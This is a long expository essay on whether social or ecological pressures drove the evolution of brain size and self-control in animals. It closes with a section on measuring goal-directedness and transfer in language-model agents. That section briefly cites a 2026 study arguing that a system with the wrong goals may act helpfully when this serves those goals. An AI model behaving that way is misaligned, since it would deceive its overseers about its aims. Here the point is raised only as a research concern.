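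Other comparisons fall between the two positions. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet appeared in all their best models for primates, but two measures of sociality were also linked to brain size. In carnivores, only the ecological variables seemed to matter.

### Why the results keep changing

Powell and colleagues ran the same analysis on their two datasets, which had identical brain measurements but took their behavioural and ecological data from different compilations. They also varied which species they included.

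| Species included | Predictors, first dataset | Predictors, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All available | Home range; active by day | Home range |
| The same species in both | Diet | Home range |
| No species in common | Diet | None |
| Only those in a 1981 collection of brain measurements | Group size; diet | Group size; diet |

The first three rows list statistically significant predictors. The last lists the variables in the best-fitting model, because there were too few species for the full analysis to find anything significant. Much of the dispute comes from the data in that row, the 1981 collection by Heinz Stephan and colleagues. It was the main basis for the claim that group size is the best predictor of primate brain size, and Powell and colleagues found a clear link with group size only among its species.

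The second row is more worrying, because even with the same species, brain data and method, the answer depended on who had compiled the behavioural data. One reason is that group size varies within a species. Groups of yellow baboons in one study population ranged from 8 to 44 animals, and across all baboons, estimates vary about twentyfold for group size and about a hundredfold for home range. The average used in a regression therefore depends on which groups researchers happened to observe.

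The behavioural and ecological variables also explain little of the variation in brain size beyond what body size explains. In the first dataset, body size alone accounted for 77% of the variation, and adding all five variables raised this only to 80%. In the second, the figure rose from 73% to 75%. Small errors in the data can easily change which variable appears to explain those two or three percentage points.

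In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) examined another source of instability, the choice of variables to include in the model. Using data on 40 primate species, they ran a model for every possible combination of six common predictors. This gave 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, with each predictor appearing in 32. They did this once for the whole brain and once for the neocortex, always controlling for body weight. The table shows in how many of its 32 models each predictor was statistically significant.

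| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit in the diet | 26 | 0 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 | 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 | 6 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 | 0 |

Analyses of the same 40 species usually linked whole-brain size to diet and always linked neocortex size to female group size. Supporters of the social hypothesis can reasonably argue that the neocortex is the better test, since their hypothesis was originally about that part of the brain. However, most of the neocortex measurements come from the 1981 collection, which may happen to favour group size.

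Wartel and colleagues also found that DeCasien and colleagues' results changed with the data used. When they added diet data from other sources, the link with fruit was no longer significant. When they kept the original predictors but used a different set of brain measurements, the link with group size became significant. They conclude that there is no empirical reason to prefer any of the hypotheses they tested.

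Birds have the same problem. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, collected published brain sizes for 1,473 species and found that datasets often disagreed. The lowest and highest figures for one species, the maroon-bellied parakeet, were so far apart that 159 other species fell between them. Some disagreements are mistakes. One dataset listed the blue-breasted fairywren, a small Australian bird, at 0.98 grams instead of the 9.8 grams given in others, which would make its brain look far too large for its body.

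Hooper and colleagues then tested for a link between environmental variation and brain size in crows and their relatives. They found none using a measure of temperature variation from Fristoe and Botero's work, but they did find a link using each of Sayol and colleagues' two scales of environmental variation. These links depended on how they classified species such as jackdaws, in which only some populations migrate. When they counted these species as residents, the p-values for the two scales rose from 0.03 and 0.04 to 0.055 and 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

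Some of this instability is less serious than it sounds. A p-value of 0.03 and one of 0.055 are nearly the same evidence, and Hooper and colleagues point out that the estimated effects hardly changed. Variable environments may have a small effect, but the 46 species in that analysis are too few to estimate it precisely. The difference between Wartel and colleagues' results for the whole brain and the neocortex can't be explained this way. The p-value for fruit never rose above 0.061 for the whole brain and never fell below 0.138 for the neocortex.

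Supporters of the social hypothesis also object that pooling all primates hides the pattern. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, by Dunbar and Shultz, argues that comparisons should separate what selects for large brains from what limits them. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* adds that primates fall into separate grades, groups of species that each have their own relationship between brain and body size. Suppose, for example, that three species in one grade live in groups of 10, 20 and 30 and have relative brain sizes of 1, 2 and 3. Three species in a higher grade live in groups of 2, 12 and 22 and have relative brain sizes of 3, 4 and 5. Within each grade, relative brain size rises by one unit for every ten additional group members. A single line fitted through all six species rises by only about a third of a unit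 for the same increase in group size.

Researchers who choose the grades could choose them to suit the hypothesis. There is some independent support here, because the regions that changed most in primate evolution include ones associated with social cognition. But a region can be active in social tasks today without having grown because of them.

### Slow adaptation

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) argue in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* that most of these studies wrongly assume brains adapt immediately to diet and social life. The standard method compares each species' brain with its current diet and social life, so it treats a monkey whose ancestors started eating leaves a million years ago the same as one whose ancestors started twenty million years ago.

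Grabowski and colleagues instead used a model in which each way of life has its own best brain size and a lineage moves toward it gradually. The speed is given by a half-life, the time a lineage takes on average to cover half the distance:

half-life = ln 2 / α

where α is the rate of adaptation. For lemurs and their relatives, a model with diet alone gave a half-life of 4.4 million years and a best brain size 28% smaller for leaf-eaters. A lineage that took to leaves 4.4 million years ago should therefore have a brain only about 15% smaller so far, and after another 4.4 million years about 22% smaller. When Grabowski and colleagues used the standard assumption for the same animals, the effect of diet disappeared.

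Across 128 primate species, the best model included diet, mating system and group size, which together explained about a third of the variation left after accounting for body size. Species with more complex mating systems tended to have larger brains. If a lineage in which each male ranged over the territories of several solitary females switched to polygynandry, its brain would be expected to be about three times as large, for its body size, after the 73 million years covered by the family tree. Group size had a slightly negative effect, mostly because of lemurs and their relatives. This would make sense if the difficulty lies in the kinds of relationships animals have rather than the number of companions.

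The social result is weaker than it looks, because one of the largest of these shifts happened only once, near the origin of monkeys and apes, and any other change on the same branch could be responsible. The estimates for diet are also imprecise. Switching to a leaf diet in a polygynandrous species was expected to halve brain size over the same 73 million years, but the standard error was nearly as large as the estimate.

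The ancestors of monkeys and apes probably already ate fruit, so the link between diet and brain size mostly reflects leaf-eaters' brains shrinking rather than fruit-eaters' brains growing. One explanation, unrelated to unpredictability, is that leaves require a large gut, which competes with the brain for energy, as in grouse. The other is that fruit kept primates' brains large because it was difficult to find, and lineages that stopped eating it no longer needed large brains. This would explain why large brains persisted, but not how they arose.

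Grabowski and colleagues conclude that no single explanation fits all primates. Among the monkeys of Central and South America, diet and mating system explained 93% of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size, though with only 32 species the model may partly be fitting noise. Among lemurs and their relatives, mating system, group size and whether a species is active by day or night mattered more. If the causes differ this much within primates, there is little reason to expect one explanation for all animals.

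### Octopuses and squid

Cephalopods are a useful test case because they have large brains and hardly any social life. Most octopuses, squid and cuttlefish live alone or in loose schools, breed once and die young. Many eat members of their own species. Cephalopods and vertebrates last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, so they evolved their brains separately.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) tests a prediction from a mathematical model of brain evolution. The model assumes that brains use energy, that larger brains can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps animals survive or breed. Social animals can get that knowledge from others. The model predicts that in animals that learn alone, brain size depends on how much food their surroundings offer to those that work out how to get it,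 and has little or no link with sociality.

The team registered its predictions in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for its result. They read 3,933 papers and collected data on 79 species, about a tenth of those alive. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those in the open water, by 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale (95% credible interval 0.08 to 1.07). For comparison, the coefficient for body size was about 0.75. Species that live closer to the surface also had larger brains. The estimate for schooling species was 0.26 lower than for solitary ones, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.17, so the difference could easily be zero.

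This is good evidence that large brains can evolve without complex societies, and so against the strongest version of the social intelligence hypothesis. It is much weaker evidence that unpredictability drives the evolution of large brains. The seafloor and shallow water are richer in food and species than the open ocean, but the study did not measure how much conditions there change or how predictable the changes are. Causation could also run the other way, as with birds in variable habitats, if larger brains let cephalopods live in more complicated places. Cephalopods' short lives also fit the cognitive buffer hypothesis badly.

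Solitary animals also face uncertainty from other individuals. Fish hunt the octopus, which has no shell to protect it, and the octopus hunts crabs and other animals. Its camouflage is useful only because other animals could otherwise see it. This fits Tomasello's broader claim, which includes predators and prey, but does not support the social intelligence hypothesis. Basava and colleagues recorded the number of predators, but too much of the data was missing for a reliable result.

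### The human lineage

Many people care most about how the two hypotheses apply to human brains, but comparison helps least there. An adult's brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy, and a child's as much as 66%, so there must have been a large benefit or some other strong reason for it to evolve to this size. However, there is only one human lineage, and a regression across primates is weak evidence about a species so far from the others. The best-known attempt to extend a primate trend to humans is Dunbar's number, the estimate that humans can maintain groups of about 150, which is based on the relationship between neocortex and group size. When Wartel and colleagues redid the calculation with more data and allowed for shared ancestry, they got 22, with a 95% prediction interval from almost zero to about 310 million.

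The main habitat explanation for humans is palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts's variability selection hypothesis. He argues that our ancestors' environments swung repeatedly between states, such as wet and dry. Lineages that specialised in one state lost out when it ended, so in the long run selection favoured those that could cope with many.

Potts's hypothesis has to explain how flexibility survives between the swings. Suppose a wet phase lasts 10,000 years, or 400 generations of 25 years, and begins with equal numbers of wet-habitat specialists and flexible individuals. If the specialists leave 1% more descendants per generation, they will outnumber flexible individuals by about 50 to one at the end, leaving enough flexible individuals to take over when the drought comes. If the advantage is 10%, the ratio exceeds 10 quadrillion to one, so no flexible individuals will be left. The hypothesis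 therefore works only if flexibility is a slight disadvantage in good times, if the swings are quick, or if flexible groups survive elsewhere and move in afterwards. It is not obvious that a large human brain is only a slight disadvantage in good times.

Sites such as Olorgesailie in Kenya preserve stone tools together with evidence of the ancient landscape, so researchers can study whether toolmaking changed after the habitat became less stable. But new tools are evidence of new behaviour, which can spread by learning or migration without any change in the brain. Such a record therefore tests the link between instability and flexible behaviour more directly than the link between instability and brain size.

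Another approach is to simulate how brains grow. Leadbeater and Thornton describe a model, used by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, that tracks how an individual divides its energy between the brain, the reproductive organs and the rest of the body over its lifetime, and how this division evolves. Applied to six hominin lines, the model reproduces many of the main patterns in the evolution of brain size. In the model, ecological challenges matter because brain development became linked to fertility in difficult environments, so selection on fertility also produced larger brains.

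The standard equation for traits that share a genetic or developmental basis shows how this can happen. The change in brain size in one generation is:

Δbrain = V × β(brain) + C × β(fertility)

Each β is the strength of direct selection on that trait, *V* is the inherited variation in brain size, and *C* is how closely brain size and fertility vary together. Suppose there is no direct selection on brain size, so the first term is zero, and selection on fertility is 0.5. If *C* is 0.02 in an easy environment, average brain size increases by 0.01 units per generation. If a harder environment raises *C* to 0.2, it increases ten times as fast, even though larger brains still don't improve survival.

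If the model is right, both hypotheses are wrong about why human brains grew, even though the environment mattered. That conclusion depends heavily on the link between fertility and brain size, however, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles can't yet explain why the link should be so tight. The model's environment is also challenging, but not necessarily unpredictable.

The cephalopod study used one branch of a theory by Muthukrishna and colleagues. A second branch, which they apply to humans, gives other people a larger role, as a source of knowledge. It occurs only under narrow conditions, in which learners copy others accurately and have access to several people who know different things. Larger brains and more shared knowledge then reinforce each other. In this account, companions are valuable because they make the world more predictable, which is nearly the opposite of the social intelligence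 hypothesis.

Tomasello's account of collaborative foraging combines the two sources, with the habitat starting the process and the partners shaping the resulting skills. DeCasien suggests that selection for technological innovation might have come first, with people later using the same parts of the brain for social life. The archaeological record might distinguish these accounts if signs of sharing and joint hunting appeared well before or well after improvements in tools.

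The fertility model is less of a problem for Tomasello's account than for explanations of human brain size that rely on the brain's usefulness. His human stages are about how people regulate what they do together, and a brain that grew for other reasons could later have been used for this. He would then have to give up the argument that the need for collaboration made brains larger, but he could still argue that this need changed how people used them.

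### Evidence that would separate the two sources

Hooper and colleagues think the debate between social and ecological explanations is badly framed, because in both, cognition evolved to reduce uncertainty. They recommend measuring that uncertainty directly, because group size and diet don't show how well an animal can predict its companions or its food.

The entropy measure used for cues in the desert-plant example would put both sources of uncertainty on the same scale. A monkey guessing which of eight equally likely trees has ripe fruit faces 3 bits of uncertainty. If it can learn enough to narrow the choice to two, learning removes 2 bits. It also faces 2 bits when guessing which of four actions a rival will take, if all four seem equally likely at first. If experience shows that the rival takes one action 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, 1.36 bits remain, so learning removes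 only 0.64 bits, less than it does for the trees. Researchers would also need to know how often the monkey makes each guess and how harmful a wrong guess is, since misjudging a rival might get it bitten, while misjudging a tree might only mean a longer walk.

The most useful species for such a test would be those in which the two sources vary independently, such as close relatives with equally erratic food but different societies, or the reverse. Across primates, fruit, home range and social system tend to change together, and no statistical model can fully separate variables that seldom change on their own.

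Testing what animals can do would be better than measuring their brains. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) gave two cognitive tasks to 96 animals from six primate species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. If this is typical, social life improves social skills, as it improved face recognition in some wasps, but doesn't by itself make an animal a better planner. The magpies' scores on nonsocial tasks suggest otherwise, but they come from comparing birds within one species. The lemur study covered only six species, so it needs repeating, ideally with a measure of how unpredictable each species' food is as well as its group size.

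## Whether the evidence reaches executive control or only brain size

Tomasello's claim is about how animals control their behaviour, but most of the comparative evidence is about brain size. A species can evolve a larger brain because it needs sharper eyesight or a better memory for places, without getting any better at supervising its own actions. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing control directly, as the lemur study did with six species. *The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) did so with 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds.

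### Two tests of self-control

The researchers used two tests similar to those given to human infants. In the A-not-B task, an animal finds food in container A three times in a row. It then watches an experimenter put food in A and move it to container B. The animal passes if it searches B first. Each animal had only one test trial, so a species' score was the percentage of its members that passed.

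In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one, and the animal has to keep using the open end instead of grabbing at the food through the wall. Each animal had ten trials with the transparent tube.

Species that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, so the team averaged the two scores for the 23 species that took both. They then tested which traits predicted performance, allowing for shared ancestry.

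| Possible predictor | All species | Primates only |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute brain volume | Strong | Strong |
| Relative brain size | Very weak | Moderate |
| Dietary breadth | Not tested | Strong |
| Share of fruit in the diet | Not tested | None |
| Group size | Not tested | None |

Relative brain size, the measure used in most of the research on birds and primates, predicted performance poorly across the whole sample. If the two tests measure control well, much of that research is only loosely connected to Tomasello's claim. Absolute brain volume predicted performance much better, except in Asian elephants. They had the biggest brains in the sample but the lowest score on the A-not-B task, and brain volume was only weakly related to scores on that task until the team excluded them.

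Dietary breadth is the number of kinds of food a species eats. MacLean and colleagues suggest that flexible animals are more likely to try new foods when their usual ones run short, which would fit the cognitive buffer hypothesis. A broad diet could also supply the energy for a larger brain. But dietary breadth still predicted the scores after the team accounted for brain volume, so they think both explanations apply.

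This is the best evidence that ecology predicts control, but it is a weak test of unpredictability. The team did not measure how predictable any species' food was, and an animal can eat thirty kinds of food in a forest where all of them are always available. Better control might also have come first and allowed some species to broaden their diets. The share of fruit in the diet and the size of the home range, which predicted brain size in other primate studies, did not predict the scores.

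### What the tests measure

*The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that these results do not provide insight into how self-control evolved. Part of the dispute is over what "self-control" means. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reserve the term for choices between two rewards in which the animal has to put up with something, such as a wait, to get the one it prefers. A monkey that goes round to the end of a tube has not made such a choice, because the movement it held back would have gained it nothing.

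*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* makes a similar distinction and places motor self-regulation, the ability to hold back a movement, among the least demanding executive functions. The three species in its title matched great apes on this with much smaller brains. Great tits averaged 80% on the cylinder task, almost as high as crows and apes, although a great tit's brain has only 3% of the volume of a raven's and 0.1% of a chimpanzee's (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018, *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*). Either the link with absolute brain volume does not hold outside primates, or the cylinder task is easy for reasons that have little to do with executive control.

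Loyant and colleagues reviewed 143 papers on such tests and doubt that many of them measure what researchers intend. If two tests measure the same ability, individuals that do well on one should usually do well on the other. They cite a reanalysis of MacLean and colleagues' data that found no such correlation between individuals. Pheasants' scores on a cylinder and on a flat barrier were also unrelated, although a bird must hold back the same peck in both.

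Species' averages on the two tests can still be correlated if something other than control affects both. For instance, a species that finds food with its hands and is used to watching people's hands may have an advantage on both. New Caledonian crows did much better on the A-not-B task after training to follow a reward that a person was moving, which suggests that untrained birds fail partly because they lose track of the food. Great apes score close to 100% on both of MacLean and colleagues' tests, but they averaged only 24% on a third test, in which pushing the door in front of the food knocks the food out of reach and the animal must open the other door.

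The lack of correlation between individuals is weaker evidence than it appears. With a single trial, an animal that passes the A-not-B task 60% of the time will score either 0% or 100%, and this kind of noise hides real correlations. Species' scores are noisy too, because an average of about 13 animals per species took that task, so one animal's choice moves its species' score by nearly 8 percentage points.

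Some inhibition tests have better support. Rhesus macaques that took three inhibition tests performed consistently when retested two weeks later, and magpies tested as juveniles performed similarly as adults. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in executive control, made marmosets worse at reaching around a barrier, so the barrier test does draw on that region, at least in monkeys. But North Island robins' scores on the cylinder task were not consistent over a year. Hunger, fear and earlier experience with transparent objects also affect scores, and a study typically tests only about 12 animals.

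These doubts also make the evidence on social life hard to interpret. Loyant and colleagues describe a comparison of seven primate species on five tests, in which species whose groups often split and merge did best. In a related comparison, orangutans and chimpanzees were the best at holding back in social situations, and gorillas and capuchin monkeys were the worst. The researchers in that comparison count orangutans among the species with the most fluid groups, which suits Tomasello a little better than the usual picture of them as solitary. Another of the studies found that more tolerant macaque species were less impulsive and less distracted by pictures of strangers than stricter ones. Schwob and colleagues' 2025 comparison of strict rhesus macaques with tolerant Barbary macaques found no difference in social cognition. The two results are compatible if social style affects impulsiveness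 but not the understanding of others. But each of these two comparisons covers only two or three species, so any other difference between the species could be responsible.

### Harsh places and unpredictable places

Comparing populations of the same species removes many differences in body, senses and brain. Woodpecker finches on Santa Cruz Island in the Galápagos live both in a dry zone near the coast and in a cloud forest about 500 metres up. Insects are plentiful all year in the forest but scarcer near the coast, especially in the dry season, and the coastal rains start at a different time each year.

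For *Coping with Uncertainty*, Tebbich and Teschke (2014) caught eight finches from the dry zone and ten from the forest and tested them in aviaries. They tested reversal learning with an orange lid and a blue one, only one of which hid food. They gave the birds a box to open, put a strange object beside their food to measure fear, and left a toy car in the aviary to measure curiosity.

Birds from the dry zone learned the reversed rule faster and were more curious, as Tebbich and Teschke had predicted. The two groups were equally good at opening the box. Contrary to the prediction, the dry-zone birds were more afraid of new objects. With a loudspeaker beside the dish, they typically took 24 seconds to start eating, compared with 10 seconds for the forest birds. Tebbich and Teschke suggest that the dry zone may have more dangerous predators.

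The reversal result fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis, and it concerns flexible behaviour rather than brain size. But the dry zone is harsher and more seasonal than the forest as well as less predictable, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of unpredictability. It also includes only one population from each habitat, so any other difference between the two sites could explain the result, however many birds were tested. The birds were wild-caught, so those from the dry zone may have become flexible through experience. Tebbich and Teschke don't know whether finches move between the two areas, which are only 15 kilometres apart. If the birds do move, interbreeding would tend to erase inherited differences.

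*Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin’s finches*, a later comparison of four species, suggests that species that dig or pry out their food differ from others in innovation because they persist longer. A bird that keeps trying will eventually open more boxes, whether or not it controls its behaviour any better.

Two experiments show that experience alone can improve cognition. Kotrschal and Taborsky (2010), in *Environmental Change Enhances Cognitive Abilities in Fish*, changed the food ration of young cichlid fish just once, and those fish learned better both as juveniles and as adults. van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019), in *Unpredictable environments enhance inhibitory control in pheasants*, raised pheasant chicks in pens divided by partitions. In two pens, they moved the partitions to random places every day for eight weeks.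 In the other two, they lifted the partitions and put them back in the same places, so all the chicks were disturbed equally.

The chicks from the unpredictable pens later pecked less at food behind a transparent barrier. They were no better at learning which of two colours marked food, so the pens had not made them better learners in general. The experiment isolated unpredictability unusually well, since both groups had the same food, warmth and space. However, chicks from each pen took only one version of the barrier test, so each version compared one unpredictable pen with one predictable pen, and any other difference between the two could have affected the result. The chicks in the unpredictable pens may also have had more practice at finding new ways round obstacles, as the test required. Even without these problems, the experiment would show that unpredictability can shape control during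 one lifetime, not that it made control evolve.

The same experiment tested whether dietary breadth predicts control, as it did across primates. The researchers offered each pheasant ten kinds of food and counted how many it tried in two minutes. The number of foods tried had no detectable relationship with performance on the barrier test. In an earlier pheasant study that Loyant and colleagues cite, birds that did worse on such tests ate a wider range of foods. A link across species need not hold within one, because an individual may try many foods out of hunger or boldness. Still, MacLean and colleagues propose that control helps animals use more foods, and a negative link within a species counts somewhat against that proposal.

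Mountain chickadees are small songbirds that hide food and depend on finding it again during harsh winters. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Vladimir Pravosudov's group in which birds with better spatial memory were more likely to survive the winter. Differences in this memory are also highly heritable, and the group has identified some of their genetic and neural basis. Hardly any other research on wild animals connects a mental ability to both survival and inheritance.

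Harshness explains this result better than unpredictability does. A seed stays where the bird put it unless something takes it, so the bird needs to remember the location accurately. Winters are longer at high elevations but arrive just as regularly, so comparing birds from high and low elevations can help separate the two explanations if the birds take both a memory test and a reversal test. If harshness alone is responsible, high-elevation birds should remember locations better but be no quicker to abandon a rule that has stopped working. They might even be slower, since lasting memories of old locations could interfere with learning new ones. If unpredictability selected for flexibility, the faster reversal learners should come from places where the timing or severity of winter varies most, whatever their elevation.

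Evidence from sticklebacks, a small fish, suggests that reliable cues matter more than environmental change. Tebbich and Teschke cite a study in which pond sticklebacks relied on landmarks more than river sticklebacks did to solve a maze. Landmarks stay in place in ponds but are poor guides in rivers. As in the fruit fly experiments, the animals used information that had been reliable where they came from.

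### Measuring selection on individuals

Comparisons between populations leave open whether better control helps animals to survive or breed. Researchers can test this by giving wild animals cognitive tests, following them for years, and checking whether the better performers leave more offspring. For a trait to evolve this way, individuals must differ in it, the differences must be partly inherited, and they must affect survival or breeding. The standard equation combines these conditions:

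R = h² × S

The equation *R* = *h*²*S* predicts how much a trait's average changes in one generation (*R*) from the share of variation that is inherited (*h*²) and how far the breeding animals are above the population average (*S*). Loyant and colleagues cite an *h*² estimate of 0.17 for inhibitory control in pheasants. If breeding pheasants scored 0.2 standard deviations above average, the next generation would gain 0.034, and a gain of one standard deviation would take about 30 generations. This is fast in evolutionary terms, so even weak selection on inhibitory control could matter if it lasted.

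Such a study tests the claim about unpredictability only if it covers several places or many years. Suppose that 60% of good reversal learners and 58% of poor ones survive each year in a steady habitat, while 55% of good learners and 40% of poor ones survive in an erratic habitat that is otherwise similar. Selection for reversal learning is then much stronger in the erratic habitat, as the claim requires. A study of either habitat alone could not detect this difference.

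Most results so far are negative. Leadbeater and Thornton describe a 2025 review by Joah Madden and colleagues in which 70% of studies relating individual performance to survival, breeding or similar measures found no effect. The other 30% are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the review also warns that researchers sometimes present patterns they noticed afterwards as firm results. The positive cases include the chickadees and the female magpies whose scores predicted their breeding success. But Sol and colleagues report that learning shows no significant heritable variation in magpies or in the North Island robin. If that is right, selection could favour the better learners in every generation without making the population better at learning.

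Researchers tested the flexibility of pheasant chicks directly, using reversal learning, and then released them into the wild. The chicks that had done better were less likely to survive. The buffer hypothesis predicts the opposite, because moving from a pen to the countryside is an abrupt change, in which flexible behaviour should help. Birds quick to abandon an old rule may also have abandoned useful habits, but the survival figures alone are not enough to establish this.

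Sol and colleagues give several reasons why studies may miss real effects. Most studies last only two or three years, and selection may come mainly from rare disasters. If a severe drought strikes one year in ten, a three-year study has only a 27% chance of including one. In social species, animals that make poor decisions can follow those that make good ones, which reduces the difference between them. Noise in the tests makes both inheritance and selection harder to detect. These are good reasons not to treat the 70% as evidence that control is useless, but they also mean that the individual studies offer little support for the claim.

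The abilities that researchers can measure best may be the wrong ones for studying executive control. *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* argues that tests should match the problems an animal faces in its own habitat, and its main example of success is food storing, in which chickadees use an excellent but specialised memory to find their caches. Sol and colleagues consider flexible decision making across many situations, including new ones, a main function of cognition. This is the ability closest to executive control, but they say it is much harder to measure.

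### A new kind of control, or more of the same

On Tomasello's account, a squirrel should be able to do something that no amount of practice would let a lizard do, which is more than scoring better on the same test. Differences between finches from two habitats, or between chickadees that perform well and poorly, cannot show this, since all members of a species belong to the same stage. MacLean and colleagues' comparison cannot show it either, because its species are mostly primates and all are mammals or birds.

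Animals may be able to pass these tests without an executive tier. Fish solve detour tasks about half the time in the studies that Loyant and colleagues reviewed. If going around a barrier requires an executive tier, then fish have one and Tomasello has placed its origin far too late. If it doesn't, good performance by apes or crows on the same kind of task is no evidence that they have one. Reversal learning has the same problem, because with only two options an animal can succeed using the simple rule of the learner in the ten-choice example. A bird that reverses faster learns better, but it doesn't necessarily have another level of control.

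MacLean and colleagues also estimated how well the ancestors of living primates would have performed. Control seems to have improved gradually, rather than in steps, on the line leading to apes, and capuchin monkeys seem to have reached a similar level separately. However, such reconstructions generally assume that traits change gradually, so they would smooth out any sudden jump.

Other findings suggest that selection improves particular abilities without improving the rest. *Heliconius* butterflies feed on pollen and have to remember routes between distant plants. Leadbeater and Thornton report that the memory centres of their brains are greatly enlarged and that they have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies, but are no better at learning smells. If growth in a brain region produced general control, it should have helped with both. Leadbeater and Thornton also reject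 the idea of a ladder from basic to human-like processes, and cite an argument that chimpanzees could learn to crack nuts by chaining simple associations. This doesn't refute Tomasello, because an associative explanation can be possible and still be wrong, but it does mean that a complicated action is not enough to establish a new tier.

Delay tests come closer to what he means, because an animal has to compare two outcomes and wait for the better one. Great apes, crows and parrots do especially well on them. But ecology hasn't clearly explained the differences between species. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* considered whether species with specialised or slow foraging are more patient. African grey parrots, which eat many kinds of food, outperformed the macaws, including two species that specialise in particular palms or trees. The conclusions are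 tentative, partly because biologists know little about how these parrots feed in the wild.

A better test of the executive tier would set a problem that habits and simple associations cannot solve. The planning simulations suggest escaping a pursuer among scattered cover. Researchers could give lizards and squirrels this kind of problem with routes they had never used, after equal practice with each part of the task. If squirrels succeeded and lizards failed despite seeing and moving well enough, that would be evidence of a difference in kind. To connect that difference to unpredictability, researchers would need to repeat the test across many lineages whose food and rivals differ in predictability.

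## Whether richer training has made AI systems more agentic: the experiments

AI researchers can train copies of one model in different environments and compare them, which is a more direct test than any comparison of lineages. Most recent studies of this kind use language models, which learn first to predict text and then, through reinforcement learning, to take actions such as searching a database or shopping on a simulated website.

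The studies usually report success rates, which can rise because a model got better at the tasks it practised, because it got better at new tasks (transfer), or because it became more goal-directed and made fuller use of abilities it already had. Showing that richer training makes AI more agentic mainly requires evidence that it makes AI more goal-directed. Transfer is also relevant, since an agent that adjusts to its circumstances should cope better with unfamiliar ones, but a model may also transfer well because it knows more.

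### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This is a different use of the term from Tomasello's, in which any lizard is goal-directed. Their measure compares how well an agent did with how well it could have done:

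GD = (R(agent) − R(random)) / (R(full use) − R(random))

Here R is the agent's average score on a task, R(random) is the score for acting at random, and R(full use) is the score the agent would get if it used its abilities fully. The measure is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance and 1 for an agent that uses its abilities fully.

Everitt and colleagues estimated R(full use) by testing the necessary abilities one at a time. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of around 10%. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if its errors were always as large as in that test.

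Choosing two of three blocks at random gives a tower averaging 15 centimetres, and choosing the tallest two gives an average of 16.25. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16 but averages only 15.6. Its goal-directedness is 0.6, because it achieved 0.6 of the 1 centimetre it could have gained over random choice. A second model measures so poorly that it could average at most 15.6. If it reaches that average, it scores 1, even though its towers are no taller than the first model's. The measure thus separates ability from motivation, which the tests on magpies may not have done.

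Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Models often took too few measurements. They measured a block's height repeatedly when that was the whole task, but less when it was only the first step in building a tower. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the method still works for newer ones.

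The measure depends on the separate tests covering every ability the task needs. A model might be good at measuring and planning but unable to keep track of the measurements while it plans. The formula would then count a limit on working memory as a lack of effort. This ambiguity is awkward because working memory is part of executive control.

It also takes the goal as given, so it can't detect a system that pursues a different one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goals may still behave helpfully when doing so serves those goals. Researchers therefore have to study a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

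### Training in a single environment

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. The environments were text versions of an online shop, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, a household and a science laboratory. For the results in the table, the model had studied examples from all of them except the box puzzle before this training. The last two columns show its average success rates in the three test environments.

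| Trained in | Characters of text per state | Steps per attempt | Gain there (points) | Success elsewhere before (%) | Success elsewhere after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 22.5 |
| Box puzzle | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 26.1 | 22.3 |
| Shop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| Household | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 23.5 | 16.8 |

Training in one environment made the model much better there and worse in all the others. Its performance in the others fell least after training in the laboratory or the box puzzle, which give it a lot to read and require long plans. Realism did not seem to matter much, since performance fell less after training in the abstract puzzle than in the lifelike household.

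The household model may have lost the most only because it learned the most. To check this, the researchers trained the box-puzzle model for twice as long, until it had gained about 68 points. It still ranked above the household model in the other environments. But four environments are too few to identify which properties matter, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

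To test one property directly, they also added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model read in half of the training attempts. After training in the shop, the model averaged 17.7% elsewhere with these details and 13.3% without them, compared with 18.0% before training. The gains after training in the household and the box puzzle were only a little over one point. The extra text mostly kept the model from losing skills and did not give it new ones.

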